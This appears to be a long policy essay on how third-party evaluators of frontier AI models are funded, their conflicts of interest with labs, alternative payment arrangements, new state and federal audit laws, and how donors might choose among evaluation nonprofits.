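A joint paper with a lab can create a conflict of interest even if no money changes hands. Apollo's recusal rule applies to financial interests, so it would not by itself stop a coauthor of its joint research with OpenAI from assessing the same methods later. Epoch wrote a joint report with Google DeepMind in 2024 and 2025 and evaluated DeepMind's models in 2025. Full editorial independence is hard to keep in a joint paper because each side can refuse to put its name to a sentence it dislikes.

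METR faces a similar problem even though it takes no fee. It developed an early version of the idea behind frontier safety policies, which describe what developers will do as their models become more dangerous, and it has advised developers on theirs. If METR later assessed whether such a policy was adequate, it might be judging its own advice. Barring everyone who has worked with a lab from assessing it would exclude many of the people who understand its systems. A better rule would allow joint work but bar the people who did it from assessing the same method for a year or two, and the final report could name the earlier joint paper.

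Apollo's published rules are weakest when Apollo also sells a product to the lab it evaluates. Suppose OpenAI paid Apollo $500,000 for an evaluation and $5 million a year for its monitoring software. The rules would allow both payments, because neither would depend on the findings and neither would be a grant or an investment. But a harsh report could put the software contract at risk, and it would be worth ten times the evaluation fee. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron created the same kind of pressure.

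The product could also bias Apollo in the other direction. Apollo's current assessment at OpenAI gives it access to the company's monitoring systems, and an evaluator that sells a replacement for such systems has a commercial reason to describe any weakness it finds in strong terms. Apollo has put the product in a separate part of the company, which should help. Promising not to evaluate any lab that is a major customer for its software would help more, though Apollo might then lose either its best customers or its most important evaluations.

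METR's ban on gifts from lab employees does not mention outside investors in the labs, and someone who left Anthropic last month and kept all their shares also seems free to give. The rule is easy to apply because METR can ask people where they work. Asking every donor what they own would be much harder, and some would refuse to answer.

Epoch's link to Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares is easier to trace than METR's indirect links, which critics have concentrated on. Coefficient Giving, which works with Moskovitz's foundation, has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, by far the most of any listed donor. Epoch publishes the size and date of these grants. Coefficient Giving also supports AVERI. Nobody has shown that the connection affected any of Epoch's work. Epoch's own investments in AI stocks give it a more direct, though probably smaller, interest of the same kind.

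FAR.AI's cap comes closest to covering this case, because it includes charities that act on behalf of for-profit developers. The cap might apply to a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, but probably not to one from an independent foundation that only holds shares. Apollo's rules have a similar gap, since they exclude investments from a lab it evaluates but not from a venture fund that owns part of that lab.

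A complete ban on donors with lab shares would exclude some of the field's oldest supporters, several of whom invested in labs early. It would be especially costly for METR, which needs tens of millions of dollars and has already given up lab fees and gifts from lab employees. METR could instead ask each donor who provides more than, say, 5% of its income about large holdings in the labs it assesses, and publish the answers in its reports. If a donor declined to answer, METR could still accept the money and report that the donor had declined.

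## Ways to pay evaluators that the lab does not control

An evaluator can refuse a lab's money or limit how much it takes, but the lab can then hire another evaluator with looser rules. A lab that pays for its own evaluation normally chooses the evaluator, negotiates the fee, decides whether to rehire them, and controls what they may publish.

These powers usually go together, but they don't have to. A learner driver in Britain pays for the driving test but cannot choose a lenient examiner, offer a higher fee, hire the same examiner for the next attempt or keep a fail off the record, so the examiner has little reason to pass a bad driver. By contrast, METR takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI chose it, can decline to invite it back, and can redact confidential information from its findings.

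So it isn't enough to ask where an evaluator's money comes from. The table shows who would hold each of the four powers under six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Choice of evaluator | Fee | Renewal | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment on stricter terms | Lab | Lab and evaluator, or a fixed scale | Lab, unless the contract runs for years | Depends on the contract |
| Pool of lab money | Pool | Pool | Pool | Pool, if the labs accept its terms |
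| Assignment, with the lab paying | Regulator or lottery | Regulator | Regulator or lottery | Depends on the regulator's rules |
| Taxes or levies | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| Philanthropy | Lab, by deciding whom to admit | Donors and evaluator | Donors for the money, lab for the access | Lab, through the access agreement |
| Insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, which may keep the report private |

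A lab can defeat any of these arrangements by withholding its training records, whoever pays the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that Brundage led, proposes that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as auditors in other fields do. Refusing would then harm the lab, provided that somebody publishes the report.

### A graded scale of independence

Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a scale instead. Their paper covers audits of AI agents in any organization, not just at frontier labs. It grades the auditor from 0 to 3 according to who controls it:

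- **0:** The agent or its operators review their own work.
- **1:** A second team in the same organization does the review and reports to the same managers.
- **2:** The organization under review hires and pays a separate organization.
- **3:** A third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

Most commissioned evaluations of frontier models would get a 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 3 for safety-critical systems. The difference between a 2 and a 3 is who appoints and pays the auditor, so better technology cannot turn a 2 into a 3.

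The scale grades appointment and payment together, so it has no grade for arrangements that separate them. OpenAI chose METR but METR's donors paid, which is neither a 2 nor a 3, and the driving test doesn't fit either. The scale also leaves out renewal and publication, so an auditor could get a 3 even if the regulator that appointed it kept every report secret.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade two other things in the same way: how much the auditor's AI tools differ from the system under review, and how hard the evidence would be to tamper with. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because somebody who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the company's own model to read the system's reports about itself, the audit gets a 0. Using the lowest grade is somewhat arbitrary, as Ghanem and Al-Bander partly concede, because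 a 2 for control may not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence.

An independent payer may not be enough, according to one of the paper's calculations. In it, an internal team checks an AI agent with a second agent from the same model family. The two agents tend to make the same mistakes, so the second catches only about 10% of the faults that the first missed. If the team reports 60% of what it finds, the audit reveals about 6% of the missed faults. An independent payer who raised the reporting rate to 100% would increase that figure only to about 10%.

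These numbers come from assumptions rather than measurements. The problem is still relevant to frontier labs, because METR and Redwood relied on AI agents for much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack.

### Direct payment on stricter terms

The smallest reform is to let labs keep paying evaluators but restrict the terms. Apollo has voluntarily adopted one such restriction, a rule against payment that depends on results, and Illinois and California have written similar rules into law. If the lab also had to pay a fixed, published rate, it could not quietly offer a friendlier evaluator more. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that publishing the terms may improve audits that clients pay for.

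The paper argues that banning results-based pay is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings. It also recommends that auditors keep audits strictly separate from consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other fields usually limit any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

Few AI evaluators could meet such a limit. If six labs each paid an evaluator $2 million and it had no other clients, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The evaluator would need seven equal clients to get below 15%, and ten to reach 10%. The paper says that AI may therefore need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. Donations would also help if the limit applied to total income. With another $12 million from donors, each lab's share would fall to about 8%.

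Another difficulty is that many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in a company that makes them. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a lab could do a narrow technical job under the lead auditor instead of waiting out a long cooling-off period. The lead auditor might then be in charge in name only, while a subcontractor did all the real work. This risk is another reason the paper gives for why it may be appropriate for lead auditors to sign their findings.

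A long contract could temporarily remove the lab's power over renewal. Suppose a lab hires an evaluator for five years at a fixed fee and cannot end the contract over a finding. The evaluator could publish a harsh report in the second year without losing the next three years' fees, though it might become more cautious as the fifth year approached. A right to publish on terms like AEF-1's would also remove much of the lab's power over publication.

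Even with all these terms, the lab still chooses the evaluator and can look for a lenient one. Giving the choice to independent directors, as Sarbanes-Oxley did for auditors, would only partly solve this.

Labs also decide which evaluations to buy. MINT Research reports that Apollo doubts it can sell developers assessments of training runs as a way to find bugs. Developers already investigate the failures that worry them, and they have the least reason to examine the cases where outside review is most needed. Rules on fees cannot make labs order evaluations they do not want.

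### A pool of lab money

Brundage suggested pooled industry funding when asked on X how his institute had paid for its audit of a Google model. Each lab would contribute to a fund, and an independent body would spend the money on evaluators. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but also favours pooled or government funding in the long term.

The sums would be small for the labs. If OpenAI paid 0.1% of the $20 billion annualized revenue it reached in 2025, it would contribute $20 million a year, more than METR received from all its donors in 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* also says that even a small levy could support a much larger auditing field.

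A well-designed pool takes over from the labs the power to choose evaluators, set their fees and decide whom to hire again. It can also take away much of the labs' control over publication by requiring evaluators to publish their findings, if the labs agree to give them access on those terms.

The main danger is that the labs capture the pool. The AI Safety Fund, the nearest existing example, began under an outside administrator, and the labs' own industry body now runs it. An independent board would help, but labs that contribute voluntarily can stop. Suppose five labs pay $10 million a year each, and the pool funds a report that badly embarrasses one of them. If that lab leaves, the pool loses a fifth of its income. Pooling the money therefore shifts the worry about upsetting a lab from the evaluator to the pool's director.

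A legal duty to contribute would remove that threat, and a large payment in advance would at least delay it. Neither would address the interests that labs share. With five contributors, one company's grudge against an evaluator may matter less, but all five may prefer research on misuse by malicious users over investigations of whether labs keep their safety promises. The people who choose the topics should therefore not work for the contributors.

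### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

Brundage also suggested on X that "auditees can pay but not select". Driving tests work this way, in that candidates pay for the test but don't choose their examiner. A regulator would keep a list of qualified evaluators, set a fee, and assign one to each lab, either by judgement or at random. The lab could pay the evaluator directly or through the regulator.

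Random assignment by a regulator prevents a lab from deciding whether to rehire an evaluator, as well as which one to hire in the first place. If the regulator draws one of eight evaluators by lot each year, each has a one in eight chance of getting the next job, whatever it wrote in its last report. Leniency would no longer win repeat work, though an evaluator might still hope for other favours from the lab, such as a software contract. Random assignment was one part of the successful Gujarat experiment, though its separate effect is unknown.

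The weakness of assigning evaluators in AI is that there are so few of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialized nonprofits and government-backed institutes dedicated to safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full-time. Evaluators also specialize. SecureBio tests for biological risks and Apollo for deception, so assigning one to do the other's work would produce a poor evaluation. A separate lottery for each subject might have only two names in it, and if one of them had a conflict of interest, the regulator would have no choice left. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole evaluation and bring in specialists for parts of it. But if the lead auditor picks the specialists, the lab may try to influence that choice.

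A lab may also object that assignment forces it to reveal trade secrets to a stranger. Brundage's institute, AVERI, tried a partial technical solution with Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026. They ran a small Gemini model inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. This hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. If such methods worked for larger models, a lab's trust in a particular evaluator would matter less.

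Enclaves still need development. The pilot used a model that fits on a single graphics processor, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and the project relied on Google's own services to verify that the enclave was genuine. The project estimated that encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, but according to MINT Research, the main burden was the legal agreements and code review. An enclave also doesn't help evaluators who need to interview engineers or read internal messages.

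### Government payment

A government could test models itself or hire others to do it, with money from general taxes or a levy on labs. Britain already tests models itself, through the UK AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the institute's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. The American equivalent has far fewer resources.

Government payment can take all four powers from the lab, but it transfers them to the government. If taxes fund the evaluators, a legislature can cut their budget after they publish a report it dislikes. A levy is steadier because the money arrives every year without a new vote, though the legislature can still repeal the levy.

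A government may also want its AI companies to grow. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he does not intend to impede the industry. An evaluator that depended on his administration's funding might worry about offending it, just as a lab's contractor worries about offending the lab.

Government procurement may be too slow. SecureBio had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model, and a public tender that took three months would have missed the release. A government could avoid this by signing contracts with several evaluators in advance and calling on one when a model was ready. Finding and keeping experts on public salaries is a harder problem.

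The public may also learn little from government assessments of AI models, because few governments say much about them, although the British institute publishes more than most. *Frontier AI Auditing* prefers private auditors under public oversight, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. It proposes a nonprofit overseer modelled on the American accounting oversight board. The government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. This would punish dishonest auditors more reliably, but labs would still choose among accredited auditors unless the overseer also assigned auditors to labs.

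### Philanthropy

Donors already pay for METR's risk assessments, and in October Anthropic was in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to pay for parts of its embedded evaluation programme themselves, according to CNBC. When donors fund the evaluator and the lab provides only access, the lab has no say over how much the evaluator is paid and cannot cut its income directly.

Even when a philanthropic donor pays the evaluators, the lab still decides whom to admit and whether to admit them again, and it can restrict publication in return for access. Philanthropy therefore leaves the lab with more power than a pool or a regulator would. It is useful mainly because it can start immediately, without a new law or an agreement among competing companies.

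The main limit of philanthropy is money, because donors can stop giving and few evaluators are as well known as METR. Philanthropy will also become harder to justify where the law requires annual audits, because donors would in effect be covering labs' compliance costs. Donations make more sense for work that labs have no duty to buy. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* asks philanthropists, AI companies, investors and insurers to fund analysis of how good the auditors are.

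### Insurers and customers

An insurer that has to pay for the damage an AI model causes has a financial reason to want an accurate evaluation. The lab would pay the insurer a premium, and the insurer would hire the evaluator and use the findings to set that premium. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls insurers "natural principals" for auditors, meaning the obvious parties to hire them. Two of its authors work for the AI Underwriting Company and so have a commercial interest in this arrangement, but the argument is sound in principle.

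Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer covers a lab for up to $1 billion and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole amount. It expects to pay out an average of $10 million a year. If weak safeguards make the real chance 3%, the average payout will be $30 million a year, which is $20 million more than the insurer priced for. It would therefore be willing to pay $2 million to an evaluator who could find the weakness. The evaluator would have no reason to please the lab, because its client would be the insurer.

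The same example shows the limits of insurance. If the accident would do $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 2% of it and will decide how much evaluation to buy based on that share. Nobody can collect on a policy after a large enough catastrophe, so insurers have the least reason to study the worst risks.

Labs could also shop for lenient insurers instead of lenient evaluators. An insurer that asked few questions would eventually lose money if accidents were common. But if the chance of an accident were 1% a year, the insurer would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and could meanwhile win many customers from stricter competitors. Insurers may also keep evaluations private, because a competitor could use the findings to undercut them.

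This market barely exists yet, and insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay anyone to assess it. The paper urges governments to decide on these requests quickly and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier labs.

Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, could also help pay for evaluations before they sign contracts to use a model. But each customer would prefer that another pay, and each cares mostly about its own losses. A hospital wants to know whether the model gives reliable medical information, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

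There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, so *Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend one. It calls for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. A compulsory levy, with an independent body assigning the evaluators, would probably reduce labs' control the most. But it would need a law, and the laws passed so far are more cautious.

### What the laws, the bill and the accord provide

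Illinois's SB 315 is the only state law that requires large frontier developers to get an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, the audit requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

In Illinois, the lab chooses its auditor and may pay it, but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results", under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The text also bars the lab from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". Latham & Watkins' summary of the enacted law, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, confirms both rules.

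The Act does not define "financial interest". An ordinary audit fee evidently does not count, because the Act allows it. But it is unclear whether the phrase covers Accenture's other business with Anthropic, or a software contract between Apollo and a lab that Apollo audits. The audit clause also has no rules on the size of the fee, renewal or changing auditors. A lab that received a critical report in 2028 could therefore hire a different auditor in 2029.

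Illinois reduces the lab's power over publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must post a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and describe and justify what it removed. It may redact only for a few listed reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or security, and not to avoid embarrassment. But the lab still chooses the redactions, and the audit clause gives the state access only to a redacted version. This arrangement is much better than a contract under which the lab must approve the whole text, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a particular redaction protected a trade secret.

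California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an "IVO may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", but, as in Illinois, the payment may not depend on the results. The law does not define a reasonable rate or specify who picks the organization for a particular audit, so the company presumably still chooses.

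SB 813 also does not require anyone to have an audit. A company might still want one because, if someone sues over harm from its AI, a court may treat an audit done to a recognized standard as relevant, though not conclusive. This gives the company a reason to pay for a favourable audit as well as a good one.

The state protects against this mainly by controlling which organizations are designated. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an organization, and these must cover conflicts of interest that impair independence. An organization that hid one company's faults could then lose its standing with every client, the penalty DeAngelo thought would keep auditors honest. Designated organizations must also report changes in their funding that bear on their independence. The law does not require them to publish the findings of individual audits.

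The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law creates a state register of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 version described a public listing with rules against conflicts of interest, to prepare for possible audit requirements. That version barred auditors from auditing companies in which they had certain financial interests, according to a California Legislature analysis. A register helps outsiders check an auditor's background, but a lab can still choose whichever registered auditor it prefers.

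The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would also create independent verification organizations. The nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill. Fathom originally proposed that the government license these organizations and authorize them to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it does not by itself take any of the four powers from the lab. According to CNBC, OpenAI supports this part of the bill and has said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

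The White House accord of September 2026 requires less than any of these measures. It is a voluntary, one-page document that encourages companies to "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator, which leaves the choice to the companies. President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC wrote the following month that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or how they would report their findings.

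## What lab income means for a donor's decision

Donors deciding which groups to support need to know whether a group's work is good and whether another donated dollar would add to it. A lab contract suggests that a well-informed buyer finds the work useful. But it also shows that someone else is willing to pay for at least some of it, so the donor's money may be less necessary.

In the earlier invented example, a lab's payment raised the chance that a group's work matters from 30% to 42%. Suppose that $1 donated to this group adds only 60 cents to its work, because the lab then pays less, while $1 donated to a similar group with no lab income adds the full dollar. Multiplying each amount by the chance that the work matters gives about 25 cents for the paid group and 30 cents for the unpaid group. The unpaid group is therefore the better choice for the donor, even though the paid group's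 work is more likely to matter. The paid group would be the better choice only if each donated dollar displaced less than about 28 cents of lab money.

### Crowding out

**Crowding out** happens when one funder gives less because another funder gave. Suppose a donor gives a nonprofit $1 million, and as a result a lab pays it $400,000 less than it would have. The nonprofit gains $600,000, and the donor has in effect given the other $400,000 to the lab.

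A donor's gift can crowd out lab payments even if those payments rise. Suppose a lab paid a nonprofit $1 million last year and would have paid $1.5 million this year, but the gift led the nonprofit to push less hard for a higher fee, so the lab paid $1.1 million. The accounts show lab income growing, but $0.4 million of the gift only replaced money the lab would have paid.

The donor may not mind losing all of that money, because the nonprofit now depends less on the lab. For example, a nonprofit that expected $2 million of its $5 million budget to come from the lab might now get $1.6 million of a $5.6 million budget from it, which lowers the lab's share from 40% to about 29%. METR's donors make an extreme version of this trade by paying for risk assessments that labs could easily afford.

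Nobody seems to have measured crowding out between donors and AI labs. The closest research is about government grants to charities. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities, most of them in social services. They adjusted for events such as natural disasters, which hide crowding out by making governments and donors give more at the same time, and estimated that a $1,000 government grant reduced private donations by $727.

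When the typical charity received a $1,000 grant, its donors hardly reacted. With fundraising held constant, their giving rose by $45. But the charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost it $772 in donations. Counting the money saved on fundraising, the charity was only $410 better off.

Other studies disagree about the size and direction of the effect. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, reports crowding out of close to 100% in Canada but signs of the opposite in a British study of lottery grants. That study compared charities whose applications had received similar scores, and the small charities that won grants seemed to attract more money from elsewhere. *Government support and charitable donations*, a review of the earlier research, found that about two-thirds of estimates pointed to crowding out. IZA World of Labor's *Does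 government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out.

The 73% estimate may not apply to a lab's contracts. Andreoni and Payne measured how donations change after a government grant, whereas a donor to an AI evaluator wants to know how a lab's payments change after a donation. They also excluded payments for services from their figures for government grants, and most lab contracts are payments for services. A lab that wants a particular test by a particular date can't get it just because a donor has paid the evaluator's rent. Crowding out could be close to zero if the evaluator charges the full price for each job, as Epoch AI tries to, but it could be complete if the evaluator uses the donation to do the same job for free.

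Their explanation probably does apply, though. A nonprofit with a comfortable lab contract may stop looking for donors, just as the charities with government grants cut their fundraising. It could then come to depend on the lab without deciding to.

A gift can also bring in money from other funders. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, such as its main partner, Good Ventures. If one of these groups is at its limit, $1 from another donor can let it accept about $1 more from Good Ventures. The gift then adds about $2 to the group's work, though Good Ventures might otherwise have spent its dollar on another good project.

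### What donations can buy that labs will not

Crowding out matters much less when a donation pays for something no lab would buy, and the clearest example is research whose results labs may not welcome. METR used donors' money for a randomized trial that found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them. Labs sell such tools, so they had little reason to fund the trial.

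Labs may also neglect whole methods and groups of people. *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that labs pay established researchers but do little to train new ones, and that they neglect alignment theory. The claim about theory is weaker now that OpenAI contributes to The Alignment Project, which funds some theoretical work. A donor should check that a gap still exists before paying to fill it.

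Donors can fund tests of publicly available models, so that the evaluator can publish the results without a lab's permission. Some donors also fund computing. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for a computing budget, which presumably makes Epoch less reliant on free credits.

A reserve can let a group turn down a contract. If a lab provides $1.5 million a year and demands the right to approve every report, a group with no savings may have to choose between signing and laying off staff. With $1.5 million in the bank, it can refuse and have a year to find other income. The reserve strengthens the group's position in every negotiation, even if it is never spent and looks like idle money to a donor.

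Donors, especially those with no ties to labs, can also make it possible for a group to refuse all lab money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a possible wave of donations from Anthropic staff and reports one donor's reasoning that money given before those donations arrive is worth more. METR could not accept gifts from current Anthropic employees, so the wave would help it less than it would help other groups.

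However, a donation cannot buy an evaluator access to a lab's models. Open Philanthropy warned in its 2025 call for proposals that tighter security would make this access harder for outside evaluators to get, and it offered to fund technical tools and audit procedures that might help. The lab would still decide whether to let evaluators use those tools.

### Are these groups short of money?

METR said in an earlier appeal that hiring was the main limit on its work and that fundraising limited hiring "to some degree", because labs pay so well. One reader replied that METR was a great choice but perhaps not the best for individual donors. Many grantmakers can fund only or mainly ordinary charities, so individuals might do more good by funding political groups that these grantmakers can't support. *Stop donating to AI safety research* similarly claims that advocacy is badly short of money but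 research charities are not.

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, certainly has money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it said it expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants in 2026. It also said that it had received no good applications to fill many critical gaps, and that it needed more staff to find people who could fill them. The post was a recruitment appeal, so Coefficient Giving had a reason to stress the shortage of staff. But it had also closed a call for proposals to save staff time, which a funder short of money would be unlikely to do.

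Good projects can go unfunded even when one funder has a large budget. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote in late 2024 that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. It estimated that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work by the researchers it supports. It also said that most other big funders in the field had real or perceived conflicts of interest, such as donors with large investments in AI companies. LTFF was raising money for itself, but these claims are plausible. A small donor with no lab shares may therefore achieve more by giving to a small project, or to a group that needs more independent money, than to a well-known group that large funders already support.

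General statements about funding gaps are a poor guide to any one group's needs. A donor will learn more by asking the group what it would do with the next $500,000, what would happen without that money, and whether it has asked a lab to pay for the same work.

### What to ask for

A donor considering a group that works with labs should ask for six things:

1. The share of its income that comes from each lab, since a combined figure can hide dependence on one company.
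2. The value of credits and other free support from each lab, and how much of it the group uses for work unrelated to that lab's models.
3. The main contract terms, especially who owns the results and who can block or edit a report.
4. How many lab projects led to a public report, and how many of those reports contained serious criticism.
5. What each lab did after criticism, including any contract or access that it renewed, reduced or ended.
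6. Which staff and directors own shares in labs, and whether they stay out of work on those labs.

Some groups already publish part of this information. MATS, a nonprofit that trains new AI safety researchers, has a *Financial Transparency* page that gives a dollar value for most of the credits it receives, including $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026 and $100,000 from Google in 2025. The page also shows that lab credits are a small part of MATS's support. About 96% of the cash donations it lists for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures.

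A group's contracts or its own confidentiality rules, such as METR's, may prevent it from answering. It can often still give a range without naming the client, such as "between 10% and 25% of our income comes from our largest lab client". If it can't, the donor should treat the missing answer as a drawback of the contract and assume a fairly high figure.

### Three invented organizations

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented nonprofits that test frontier models. A donor with $1 million has asked each of them the six questions and what reserves they hold.

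| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $4 million | $8 million | $6 million |
| Share from labs | 85%, all from one lab | 40% from four labs, at most 15% from any one | None |
| Free credits per year | $0.3 million from the same lab | $0.4 million from four labs | $1.5 million from two labs |
| Control of publication | The lab must approve each report | Labs may redact secrets only | Labs may redact secrets only |
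| Last ten lab projects | 2 public reports, neither critical | 7 public reports, 3 critical | 8 public reports, 4 critical |
| After criticism | No cases | Two labs renewed, one left | Both labs invited it back, one after six months |
| Staff with lab shares | 5 of 20, who work on that lab's models | 2 of 35, who stay out of work on those labs | None |
| Reserve | None | $2.4 million | $1 million |

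Alder may do excellent work, but outsiders have seen little of it. The lab's repeat business is only weak evidence of quality, since Alder has never publicly criticized the lab. A general donation might let the lab pay less. It also wouldn't make Alder much more independent, because $1 million would replace the lab's $3.4 million in yearly fees for only about three and a half months. The donor should decline general support and offer to reconsider if Alder gets the right to publish without the lab's approval. If the lab refuses, it should pay the whole cost of what is in effect private consulting.

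**Birch** has the best evidence that labs value honest work, because two of them renewed their contracts after critical reports. It also survived losing the third as a client. Its reserve would cover two years of fees from its largest client, so adding to the reserve would help only a little. General support carries some risk of crowding out lab payments, since Birch could use it to charge labs less.

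But Birch also wants to spend $1 million on a study of whether labs finish the safety tests they promise before releasing a model. All four of its clients declined to contribute. The study would rely on public documents and interviews with former employees, so no lab could stop it by withdrawing access. A donation for this study would probably displace no lab money.

**Cedar** takes no fees, so a gift can't reduce what labs pay it, though the gift might displace other donors. Access is a bigger concern, because a lab can limit even unpaid work. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Cedar should be able to say what its staff would do if either lab denied it access for a year.

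Cedar uses $0.5 million of its credits to test the two labs' models and the other $1 million for unrelated research. If the donor paid for the computing used in the unrelated research, Cedar would be more independent but would do no more research, because the money would only replace credits it now gets for free. Paying for more researchers would add research, as long as the labs keep giving Cedar access.

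On these facts, the donor should fund Birch's study. Cedar's new researchers are a good second choice, and would come first if another donor would fund Birch's study.
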